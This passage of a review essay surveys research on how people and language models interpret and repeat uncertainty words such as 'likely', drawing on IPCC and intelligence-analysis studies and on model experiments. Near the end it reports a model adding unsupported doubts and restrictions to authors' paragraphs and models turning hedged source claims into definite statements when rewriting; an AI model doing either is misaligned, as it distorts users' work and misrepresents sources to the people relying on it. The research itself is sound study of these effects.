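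This is the closest human parallel to a hedge that causes neglect. When a summary is nearly always right, the label "This may be inaccurate" directs attention to the rare error, while "Nearly all of these items are correct" describes the same record but directs attention to the accurate items. The first wording prompts the reader to look for reasons to doubt that the minister resigned. Direction can also affect actions. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate an area when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability".

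The parallel is not exact, because "unlikely" describes an event and a hedge describes a piece of text. The participants rated agreement among scientists and the strength of the evidence, and the experiments set no correct value for either, so a lower rating does not by itself show neglect. The wording did not change how worried people felt about 3 °C of warming, though it did affect concern in the experiment with 873 people. Juanchich and colleagues also think negative phrases can properly be used to tell readers that they can set aside a claim, such as the claim that current climate change is natural.

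### The defence of verbal terms

Most people prefer to express uncertainty in words because words seem more natural to them and exact numbers can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The IPCC also has reason to use words because its authors often disagree about a probability. Budescu and colleagues accept that a word can cover this disagreement and signal that no single value sums up the evidence.

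This is a good argument against writing "73%" when nobody knows the figure so exactly, but a much weaker one against writing a range. The IPCC defines "very likely" as 90–100%, so printing that range beside the words commits the authors to nothing new. The words also add vagueness the authors did not intend. Budescu and colleagues find it hard to believe that any author who wrote "very likely" about past temperatures had a probability below 70% in mind, yet a quarter of their readers understood it that way. The combined format also keeps the words for readers who like them.

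Two IPCC authors disagreed about the 24-country study in comments to Verma and colleagues. Shreekant Gupta thought the IPCC should consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need for change because, he said, policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and none had "raised any serious objection". The absence of objections is weak evidence of understanding, because someone who reads "very likely" as 70% would find the sentence sensible and have no reason to object. Budescu calls this an "illusion of communication".

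The defence is strongest where no number exists. An author team with little evidence and conflicting studies could give a numerical range only by inventing one, so the IPCC scheme rightly lets it report "limited evidence, low agreement" instead. A developer who has never checked a source is in the same position and can at least write that nobody has measured the source's accuracy.

### What single sentences can and cannot show

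These experiments are good evidence that wording alone changes what people understand. Participants read about the same events, and in most comparisons the researchers assigned the wording at random. The pull toward 50% also appeared in all 25 samples, so it is not limited to American students or to English.

However, the participants were mostly members of the public, while the IPCC writes mainly for governments, whose officials may know its definitions well. Juanchich and colleagues say that researchers still need to test the effects of direction on climate scientists and policymakers. Participants also read one sentence at a time and had to put a number on a highlighted word, which makes people think harder about that word than they would when skimming a long report. In normal reading, people might overlook a range in brackets or never open the table, so the advantage of putting numbers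 in the sentence could be smaller or larger than in the experiments.

Most of the tests also measured how people understood the terms without asking them to make a decision based on that understanding. Reading "very likely" as 70% instead of 90% makes no difference to someone who would act at any probability above 50%, but it does to someone who would act only above 80%. The experiments don't show how often such a misreading would change a real decision.

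These experiments also cannot show how a language model would respond. One later experiment examines that question with US climate reports. Models learn from text in which most writers use "likely" without the IPCC's table in mind, which is a reason to suspect that they pick up the everyday meanings too.

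## Intelligence assessment: experiments on standard terms and source ratings

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The answer surprised the planners, who had assumed much lower odds.

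In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 article for intelligence officers, Kent describes asking the other board members what chance of an attack they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had gone over the text together and agreed on the words without noticing that they disagreed about how likely an attack was.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give such phrases fixed meanings. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but found these distinctions finer than either the evidence or the words could support. They then chose five probabilities and gave each a term: "almost certain" for 93%, "probable" for 75%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for 30% and "almost certainly not" for 7%, with margins of 5 to 12 points. They reserved "possible" for events that analysts could neither rule out nor put odds on, and banned modifiers such as "serious".

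Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", thought prose could convey only a general sense of the odds and wanted to keep phrases such as "may well". Kent gave up hope of printing the table in every estimate. He also conceded that many readers are poets too and may miss the exact meaning of a carefully chosen term.

Kent noticed two problems that also affect warnings in a model's context. First, writers often soften "it is likely" to "we believe it is likely". If "we believe" and "it is likely" each mean 75%, the combined probability is about 56%, although the writer almost never intends to lower it. Second, "reportedly" doesn't indicate how accurate a report is, because analysts handle reports that range from almost certainly true to almost certainly nonsense.

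*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's article, used questionnaires from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to test which terms already had an agreed meaning. Wark counted a term as agreed if at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. "Probably" and "likely" easily met this threshold, with 90% of analysts placing "probably" within 10 points of 75%. "Serious possibility" did not, as only 49% of analysts were near the most common answer. At least a fifth of respondents thought "reportedly" had no numerical meaning. The choice of word therefore matters, though the sample may be skewed because people who dislike numbers may not have returned the form.

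### Directive 203

US intelligence agencies now have an official version of Kent's table. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, published it in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts who state a likelihood must use one of two sets of terms.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
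| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Directive 203's ranges meet only at their endpoints, while the IPCC's overlap. The two schemes also define the same terms differently. An 85% chance is "very likely" under Directive 203 but only "likely" for the IPCC, and a 60% chance is "likely" under the directive but "about as likely as not" for the IPCC. A model that reads a climate report and an intelligence report in the same context would need both tables.

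The directive also requires analysts to explain why they are uncertain, such as old or missing information, and to separate what sources reported from what analysts concluded. They must describe the quality of their sources, including each source's access to the facts, possible bias and motives, the age of the information and the risk of deliberate deception. A developer could describe the news summary similarly: "A program compiled this from agency reports on 20 September. Past errors were mostly in background dates." Those two sentences address two of the possible concerns that "This may be inaccurate" doesn't specify.

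Reviewers who grade reports against the directive's standards agree at least fairly well, and training can improve their agreement substantially, according to *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*. The directive still appears to be in force. ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, included it in April 2026, under a notice that all the policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

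### Why likelihood and confidence are separate

Like IPCC authors, intelligence analysts rate their confidence in the evidence separately from the likelihood of an event. An analyst might put the chance that Peter Holm is still minister at 80% after reading ten independent reports, or after reading one report that is a week old. In the second case, a single new report could change the estimate a great deal, so an official who can wait has more reason to do so.

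Directive 203 prohibits analysts from stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In a sentence such as "We have low confidence that an attack is likely", a hurried reader could take "low confidence" to mean that an attack is unlikely.

A National Intelligence University paper, completed in 2019 and released by ODNI in 2024, describes how the rule came about. US estimates in the early 2000s, including the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, often stated confidence levels without defining them. The 2007 version of Directive 203 required a level of confidence but didn't define it either, so agencies adopted different criteria. Senior officials' questions then showed that sentences combining confidence with likelihood confused them. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered that the president's daily briefing state the two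 separately, and the 2015 directive extended the rule to all agencies.

The confusion continued, partly because the new directive still did not define high, moderate and low confidence. Most reports seem to default to "moderate". The university's paper also finds a problem in the concept of confidence itself, because source quality affects both the probability and the confidence. It gives the example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia but reports low confidence in that judgement. This makes no sense, whereas "probably" with moderate confidence does. In a study of source ratings, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that a 99% probability leaves so little room for error that low confidence would contradict it.

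The university's paper sets out four options: improving the guidance, making the concept more rigorous, replacing it, or leaving it alone. Its evidence comes from readers' comments and internal debates. These show that some officials misread combined statements, but nobody measured how many did or whether separate sentences helped.

### Experiments with the US and NATO terms

In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the Directive 203 terms on 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports, two for each of the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four formats, then asked for the lowest, best and highest probability the report's writer could have meant.

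They measured agreement by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official one by the total span of both. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges overlap by 10 points across a total span of 19, so the agreement is 53%.

| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates in the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
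| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

As in the climate studies, brackets worked best, but this experiment also recorded how often people looked up the definitions. Only 47% of the table group opened the table, and those who did opened it for an average of two statements out of eight. Their overlap was 44%, compared with 66% for brackets. Even these people rarely had the definition in front of them when they answered, so much of the table's weakness could come from people not consulting it.

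Agreement was much higher than in Budescu's 24-country study. Wintle and colleagues think the directive's separate ranges are less confusing than the IPCC's overlapping ones. Their participants interpreted "likely" as 73% on average, which is slightly further from 50% than the middle of the official range. The pull towards 50% appeared only for the stronger terms. Whether readers seem too cautious therefore depends partly on the ranges an organisation assigns to its terms.

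None of these experiments included numbers without words. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) added that format in a study of 1,202 Canadians and Americans. The study used NATO's five-term scale, where "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. Each participant saw the scale, then read one invented forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. The forecast gave the probability as a word, a numerical range, or both.

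Among participants who had seen the full scale, 40% of those who read only the word gave a best estimate within the word's range, compared with 69% of those who read only the range and 69% of those who read both. Adding the word to the range made no measurable difference. Among those who read only the word, people who reopened the scale just before answering did better than those who didn't, but still worse than the groups whose forecasts included numbers.

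In the words-only group, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. About 37% of this group answered almost exactly 50%, compared with 9% of the combined-format group and 6% of the numbers-only group. Mandel and Irwin suspect that many of these people meant "I don't know", and that about one in ten could not connect the words to numbers. The phrase "half of these civilians" may also have prompted some of the 50% answers, though it appeared in every format. Without the participants who answered almost exactly 50%, the medians for both terms fell within NATO's ranges.

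Mandel and Irwin also warn that a reader may mistake the range in "likely (60–90%)", which defines the word, for the analyst's own range for the event. The analyst's range might be 70–75%. They recommend leaving out the word and giving the specific range. A developer who writes "correct 60–90% of the time" should likewise make sure the range comes from the source's record and not from a glossary.

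### When a probability sounds like advice

In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) studied what else readers take from a verbal forecast. Participants in two experiments (258 and 601 people) imagined asking a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser said a large rise was "unlikely" or "likely", or gave a chance of about 20% or 70% (25% or 75% in the second experiment). In the story, the participant bought the stock after a high forecast and did not buy it after a low one, then learned whether it had risen.

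After a low forecast, the adviser who had said "unlikely" lost more credibility than the one who had given a number if the stock rose, but was more credible if it fell. After a high forecast, the format made no difference. Collins and Mandel explain this by the direction of the phrases, which Juanchich and colleagues studied in climate forecasts. "Unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, so the outcome makes the adviser look clearly right or clearly wrong. "A 20% chance" of a rise draws attention to the rise, and the advice is harder to infer.

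To test this explanation, participants in the second experiment rated, before the outcome, how clearly the forecast communicated a probability and how clearly a recommendation. They rated the recommendation in "unlikely" as clearer than its probability. For numbers, they rated the probability as clearer. The results for "likely" pointed the same way as those for "unlikely" but were not statistically significant.

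On average, participants took "unlikely" to mean 48%, although answers varied widely. A 48% chance would be a weak reason to avoid the stock, yet they found the advice against buying relatively clear. They seem to have taken that advice from the word itself more than from the probability they attached to it. A warning such as "This summary may be unreliable" could have a similar effect if a model treats it as an instruction to ignore the summary.

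Collins and Mandel recommend giving forecasts as numbers and stating advice separately, with reasons. For the news summary, the developer could write "98% of reports about who holds an office are correct", then add a rule for which takes precedence when the summary and the model disagree. The model then has both the evidence and the instruction, and doesn't have to infer one from the other.

### The case for numbers, and the objections

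In *Words or numbers*, Dhami and Mandel (2021) argue for communicating probability with numbers instead of words. After the intelligence failure that preceded the Iraq war, nearly all the intelligence organisations that set rules for communicating probability chose standard terms with defined ranges. Dhami and Mandel accept that numbers are harder for analysts to produce and that readers with weak numerical skills may misunderstand them. But they argue that training and practice can reduce these problems, while vagueness is inherent in words.

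Numbers also make it possible to check whether a forecaster is calibrated. Mandel and Irwin cite an earlier suggestion that some forecasters prefer words because vague forecasts are harder to prove wrong.

People often object that putting a number on a judgement makes it look calculated when it wasn't. Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit raised this objection when their director, Alan Barnes, introduced scores out of ten beside the verbal terms. According to Wintle and colleagues, Barnes reported that the analysts grew used to the numbers over the eight-year trial and paid more attention to their own judgements. This is encouraging, but the report comes from Barnes, who promoted the change.

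Some doubt that the public can use numbers, but defined terms do not avoid this problem, because people with weaker numerical skills also interpreted the terms less in line with their definitions in both experiments with the official scales. Mandel and Irwin concede the more basic problem that numbers can be ambiguous too. "A 60% chance" might mean exactly 60%, at least 60% or roughly 60%, and people tend to interpret a range to suit their existing views.

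The experiments support Dhami and Mandel's main claim, because readers understand the intended probability much more accurately when it is given as a number. The experiments do not show that analysts' numbers are accurate or that officials make better decisions with them.

### NATO's source ratings

A probability expresses how likely a conclusion is, but analysts also need to know how much to trust each report behind it. The British Admiralty developed a code for this during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. The code rates the source with a letter and the information with a digit.

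| Letter | Reliability of the source | Digit | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Completely credible |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter depends on the source's record, and the digit depends on how well the claim fits with other information. The news summary might be rated B. Its report of the resignation would then be B6 if no other information supports or contradicts it, while its claim that Anna Lind took office in 2019 would be B5, because many other documents give 2022. The code can therefore distinguish between these two claims, which a single warning above the summary cannot do.

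The code works only if the two ratings are independent. Kelly and colleagues cite research from 1968 in which people mostly assigned matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. They also cite later work suggesting that people use the source's reputation to judge the claim. If so, a reader who combines the letter and the digit counts the source's reputation twice.

Readers also interpret the codes inconsistently. In a 1975 study that Kelly and colleagues describe, US Army captains read reports with different codes and chose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. The captains also assigned a probability to each code. In about a third of cases, their choices did not match the probabilities they assigned.

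Kelly and colleagues asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 non-analysts to rate reports with different codes. Better letters and better digits both raised the ratings, and the digit mattered more when the source was reliable. Whether the letter or the digit had more effect depended on the question. Analysts thought a confirmed claim from an unreliable source (E1) was more likely to be accurate than an improbable claim from a reliable one (A5), but they rated the A5 report as more trustworthy. Non-analysts also rated A5 as more trustworthy but saw no clear difference in accuracy.

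Participants gave most of these ratings twice, so Kelly and colleagues could test whether conflicting codes such as A5 make people less consistent, as an earlier study had found. They suspected that the earlier study's scoring method favoured extreme answers, and used one that did not. With that method, the analysts were least consistent on matching codes such as A1 and E5, so the earlier result may have come from the scoring.

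### From human readers to language models

Climate and intelligence researchers used different scales and subject matter, but both found that a defined term conveys its meaning poorly unless its numerical probability appears beside it. Both also found that negative terms have effects that their probabilities don't explain.

IPCC authors and intelligence analysts differ most in how they describe evidence. IPCC authors grade a whole body of research by its quality and agreement, using published criteria. Intelligence analysts rate individual sources and reports, but Directive 203 does not define the confidence levels for them. Developers are usually closer to the analysts' position, because they have one search result or summary and little to compare it with. They can describe sources as intelligence analysts do and, where several documents cover the same question, grade agreement separately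 as the IPCC does.

The human findings suggest several predictions about models.

| Finding in people | Prediction for models |
|---|---|
| Readers place strong terms too close to 50% | Asked what a report means by "very likely", a model gives a figure below the report's own definition |
| A range beside the term works better than a separate table | "Likely (55–80%)" beside a claim produces closer estimates than a definition at the top of the prompt |
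| Numbers work as well alone as with words | Removing the word and keeping the range leaves the model's estimate about the same |
| Negative phrases direct attention to reasons for doubt | "A few items are wrong" lowers the adoption rate more than "Nearly all items are right" |
| "Unlikely" conveys advice more clearly than a probability | After a verbal warning, a model rejects the source more often than its own estimate of the source's accuracy justifies |
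| Officials confuse confidence with likelihood | Changing "high confidence" to "low confidence" beside a fixed probability changes the model's estimate of that probability |
| Reliability and credibility both affect ratings | A model responds to both parts of a code, and their relative weight depends on the question |

Testing the second prediction would also help explain the human result. Half of the participants with a link to the table never opened it, but a definition at the top of a prompt is always part of the model's input. If models still do better with the range beside the claim, failure to look up the definition cannot be the reason. Testing the fifth prediction requires measuring both the model's estimate of the source's accuracy and the same model's final answer, because a low adoption rate alone could result from a low estimate of that accuracy.

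## Tests of how models interpret and repeat uncertainty words

A model that reads "The minister has probably resigned" has to work out what probability the writer meant by "probably" before it decides whether to trust the source. If it summarises or rewrites the sentence for somebody else, it also has to preserve that probability. Researchers have mostly tested these two skills separately, and models are much better at the first.

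### Translating words into probabilities

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models and 94 people on sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets." Each sentence used one of 14 uncertainty expressions, and respondents estimated how probable the speaker thought the claim was. Respondents couldn't know how many pets the boss had, so they had little reason to mix in their own opinions.

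The researchers scored each answer by the percentage of human answers that matched it exactly. Always giving the most common human answer would score 27.6%. Individual people averaged 17.6%, because they disagree with one another. Seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than the average person, led by Google's Gemini with 25.4%, while two small models scored 8.1% and 11.1%. This measure favours typical answers, and the models' answers varied much less than people's. A high score shows that a model can match the usual interpretation of "likely", but not that it can detect when a writer uses the word unusually. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human estimates for some but not all English terms, and also diverged from people in Chinese contexts.

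A larger comparison, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026), tested expressions without a speaker or a claim. Nineteen models gave a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, and the researchers compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but they tended to give higher numbers for the others. This differs from the pull towards 50% among readers of climate reports, because higher numbers move "unlikely" towards 50% but "likely" away from it. The researchers didn't give the models any official definitions, so the test doesn't show whether the models would apply the IPCC's ranges to an IPCC report.

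The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The human average is misleading because people split into two groups, one that places "possible" near zero and one that places it near 50%. The models' figure is therefore close to what many people mean.

Models also differ from one another. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, then asked the same model in a separate query what number that word represents. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Four small models had average errors above 25 points, which is what always answering 50 would give. Asking models to explain their answers made each model more consistent with itself but increased the differences between models. In one trial, a small OpenAI model gave "almost certain"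 a probability of 1%, because it was estimating how often the text of the prompt would occur naturally. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) also found that models agree on the order of such words more than on their values, and warns against using one conversion table for every model. Switching to a cheaper model may therefore change what "likely" means in an existing prompt.

### The same question in seven languages

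In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) examined how people interpret hedges written by a model. GPT-5 mini wrote answers to factual questions with varying degrees of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. Native speakers then gave the lowest and highest confidence that each answer seemed to convey.

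Speakers' ranges averaged 23 points wide in English and 29 in Hindi, so a single number for a hedge leaves out much of its vagueness. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest expressions as more confident than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers read the strongest ones as less confident. These differences could come from the languages, the small groups of seven to ten people, or the words GPT-5 mini used in each language.

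Terranova and colleagues also built programs to predict the human readings. A simple method that looked up the most similar expressions in the annotated set was off by 7.5 points on average. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model they trained for the task, was off by 18 points. The 560 expressions in the data may have been too few to train it well.

### When the model doubts the claim

Belem and colleagues repeated their test with statements that were plainly true or false, such as claims about capital cities. The right answer still depended only on what the speaker believed, but the six best models gave false statements an average probability 7 points lower than true ones. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. People's answers shifted much less. In another test, with 400 statements from school science, nine of the ten models showed a significant gap of about 6 to 17 points.

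The models' own knowledge distorted their reading of somebody else's words, though it would have been relevant if they had been asked how likely the statements were. This distortion can lead a model to count its prior knowledge twice. Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no claim a 20% chance, and a source that is right 80% of the time endorses it. Bayes' rule raises the chance to 50%. If that low starting probability also leads the model to read the source's 80% as 73%, the result is only about 40%, because the prior knowledge has lowered both the starting probability and the weight given to the source.

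The 2024 paper also describes ChatGPT writing headlines for two similar passages, each of which said that scientists thought something "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are causing climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccination and autism, which ChatGPT rejects.

Newer evidence does not support models' own beliefs as a general explanation for changes like these. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) found no meaningful correlation between how far models agreed with scientific claims and whether they strengthened or weakened those claims when rewriting them. They did not ask the models to estimate how probable a speaker thought a claim was, so their results don't show whether current models still misread speakers they disagree with.

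### What rewriting does to a hedge

For rewriting tasks meant to preserve meaning, Belem and colleagues define certainty distortion as the share of rewrites that express more or less certainty than the original.

Five models rewrote 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared each original with its rewrite and judged which expressed more certainty, without being told which was the original.

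| Task | Lowest distortion | Highest distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5% | 64.0% |
| Report it as a newspaper would | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3% | 38.3% |
| Simplify it for a patient | 12.5% | 26.8% |

On the scientific sentences, three models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two raised and lowered it about equally often. On the radiology sentences, four of the five mostly raised it. Newspaper style explains only part of the distortion. The same judge found distortion in 23.9% of real news sentences about the same findings, about half the lowest rate for the models, though the journalists weren't working under the same instructions.

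These rates include slight shifts that many readers might not notice. The 129 people who compared a sample of the texts agreed only weakly. GPT-5.4 mini was closer to their average opinion than a typical participant was, so it is a reasonable judge of an unclear quantity.

Larger models did not reliably do better. On the news task, distortion fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, but it was 44.3% for GPT-5.4 nano and 46.1% for the full GPT-5.4. The full GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it.

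When models rewrote text repeatedly, most of the change in scientific findings came in the first rewrite, but certainty in radiology sentences kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised it in 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and in 40% after five.

In this invented example, a hedge disappears in two steps. A news agency reports, "Anna Lind may have resigned as transport minister on 14 September, two officials said." The program that compiles the daily summary shortens this to "Officials say Anna Lind resigned as transport minister on 14 September," which drops "may have" but still attributes the claim to officials. A second program then turns the summary into a list of key facts, which includes "Anna Lind resigned as transport minister on 14 September." The model that answers readers' questions sees only this list, so it can't pass on the original uncertainty even if it interprets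 "may have" exactly as people do.

A reliability figure for the source can correct for this only if someone measured it on the final text. Editors checking the agency's original articles would not have counted "may have resigned" as an error when Lind stayed in office. Putting their figure beside the list's unqualified statement that Lind resigned would make that statement look more reliable than it is.

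### Asking models to preserve uncertainty

Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty. Together, these instructions reduced average distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Only the instruction about certainty removed most of the tendency to overstate certainty. The remaining errors were roughly balanced between too much certainty and too little, which improves the average but still leaves individual sentences distorted.

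*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested how Gemini 2.5 Flash interprets uncertainty in medical records and whether it preserves that uncertainty when rewriting them. Given definitions of five levels of uncertainty, the model chose the right level for phrases such as "possible pneumonia" 78% of the time. But it kept the original level for only 46% of the conditions it mentioned in summaries and 39% of those in versions for patients. It turned about two in five into definite statements. Instructions to preserve uncertainty raised the figures to 63% for summaries and 46% for patients' versions. These rates are approximate because a rule-based program labelled the phrases, and reviewers found only 82% of a sample correct. Labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap between interpretation and rewriting.

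Some requests lead models to add uncertainty that the source doesn't express. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs that analysed results, GPT-6 Astra added 1.3 doubts and restrictions per 100 words that were unsupported by the text it received, compared with 0.04 in the originals. It also weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims. It added almost no unsupported doubts or restrictions when asked only to polish the writing, but many when asked for scientific accuracy with no mention of reviewers.

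Two PhD students checked 60 of the added qualifications, from three models, against the full papers. Both judged 36 redundant and 16 warranted. When GPT-6 Astra went further and retracted a claim, the change was usually justified. But if a program tells one model to "check this summary for accuracy" before passing it to another, the first model could add hedges more because of the request's wording than because of any weakness in the source.

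### Hedges written by another model

A hedge from another model is weak evidence of that model's confidence or accuracy, even when the hedge is passed on unchanged. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) estimated how confident 13 models were when they used each hedge by sampling more answers to the same question and checking whether they contradicted the first. The confidence behind a phrase such as "I think" was fairly stable within one set of questions but changed between sets, and different phrases often reflected similar confidence. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) had found the same pattern for accuracy. The share of answers with a given hedge that were correct varied from one set of questions to another.

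The meanings people give to uncertainty words are only a partial guide to models' hedges. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used human ratings of 115 expressions to convert models' hedges into numbers. The numbers helped predict which answers were correct in seven of eight tests, but did worse than chance in the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on school mathematics. Asking the first model for a percentage instead makes its claim clearer to the second model, but may not make it more accurate. In the tests by Terranova and colleagues, models' stated percentages matched their accuracy less well than their hedges did.

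### Why correct interpretation is not enough

Suppose a source calls a claim "likely", and a model correctly takes this to mean 75%. That figure is the source's confidence, which may differ from its accuracy. If the source's "likely" claims are true only half the time, the model should use 50% instead, and should then compare that figure with its confidence in its own answer. The translation tests require neither step, so a model could get a perfect score on them and still show neglect or deference when it answers a question.

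A model can also misread an uncertainty word and still rely on the source appropriately. If it takes a word meant as 75% to mean 90%, its choice between the source's answer and its own changes only when its confidence in its own answer lies between those two figures.

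## Experiments that add uncertainty statements to the context

An experimenter can test whether an expression of doubt affects a model's answers by asking the same question many times and changing only that expression. In an early experiment of this kind, models answered more accurately after words of doubt than after words of certainty.

### Fifty ways to begin an answer

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) collected 50 phrases that express certainty, express doubt or mention a source, and added each one to trivia questions. For example, "What is the capital of France?" became "What is the capital of France? I think it's...", and the model continued from there. They used 200 questions from each of three collections and 53 about capital cities. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

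GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on the phrase. On the capital cities, it was right 14% of the time after "We realize it's" and 100% of the time after many other phrases. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Across all four collections, accuracy averaged 47% for phrases that weaken a claim and 40% for phrases that strengthen one. Verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that the next words are true, accounted for most of this gap. Mentioning a source usually helped. Accuracy on TriviaQA was 66% with "Online says it's" and 63% with the question alone, although the model had not looked anything up.

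Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile, a large collection of training text that includes pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On those pages, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people giving help often hedge to be polite. A model trained on such text may therefore associate "I'm sure it's" with a writer who doesn't know the answer.

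The counts fit the result, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the effect changes when a model is trained on text with different frequencies. They ruled out the possibility that models simply do worse after unusual phrases, because accuracy had almost no correlation with how unusual a phrase was.

Some prompts also used phrases with numbers, such as "I'm 90% sure it's". Accuracy usually peaked between 70% and 90%, then fell at 100%. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%" from the same sites, 44 were negated, as in "not always 100% reliable", and only three expressed complete certainty. The number in the prompt also predicted accuracy poorly. After "I'm 90% sure it's", GPT-3 was right only 57% of the time on TriviaQA.

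Hedges had a smaller advantage in better models. On TriviaQA, they beat expressions of strong certainty by 7.6 points for GPT-3, 5.3 for a later version trained to follow instructions, and 2.9 for GPT-4. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. A more basic limit is that the phrase introduces the model's own answer, so the prompt contains no claim from an outside source for the model to accept or reject. The experiment does show that a hedge can change an answer for reasons unrelated to how much doubt it expresses.

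### When the prompt includes a claim

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, adapted 18 expressions from that experiment and attached them to 1,000 claims, half true and half false. They tested ten open-weight models with prompts such as "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?" The right answer was always yes, even when the claim was false, because the question was about the user's belief.

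The models confirmed beliefs in true claims more often than beliefs in false ones. The gap was 28 percentage points for beliefs expressed with "believe", 49 with "am certain" and 50 with "vaguely remember", so it didn't follow the strength of the belief. With "seriously doubt", it reversed to −14 points.

Complete certainty again had an unusual effect. The five largest models were right at least 73% of the time when the user claimed to be anywhere from 0% to 80% confident. At 100% confidence, their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 percentage points, while their accuracy on true claims hardly changed.

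Nguyen and Salim attribute the errors to "task confusion", in which the model checks whether a claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of responses consisted mainly of fact-checking. When the claim was false, those responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. The difference could come from the prompts that lead to fact-checking rather than from fact-checking itself, so they also tested instructions that forbade or required it. With "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", forbidding fact-checking raised average accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, and requiring it lowered accuracy to 37%.

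These errors are a form of neglect, because users are excellent sources on what they believe and the models gave their statements too little weight. The models did this because they answered a different question, not because they misjudged the users' reliability. A model could make the same mistake with the news summary if a reader asks only what it says about Anna Lind's appointment. A developer who wants the model to report a source's claims may gain more by stating that task clearly than by choosing a better hedge.

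### Obedience to stated certainty

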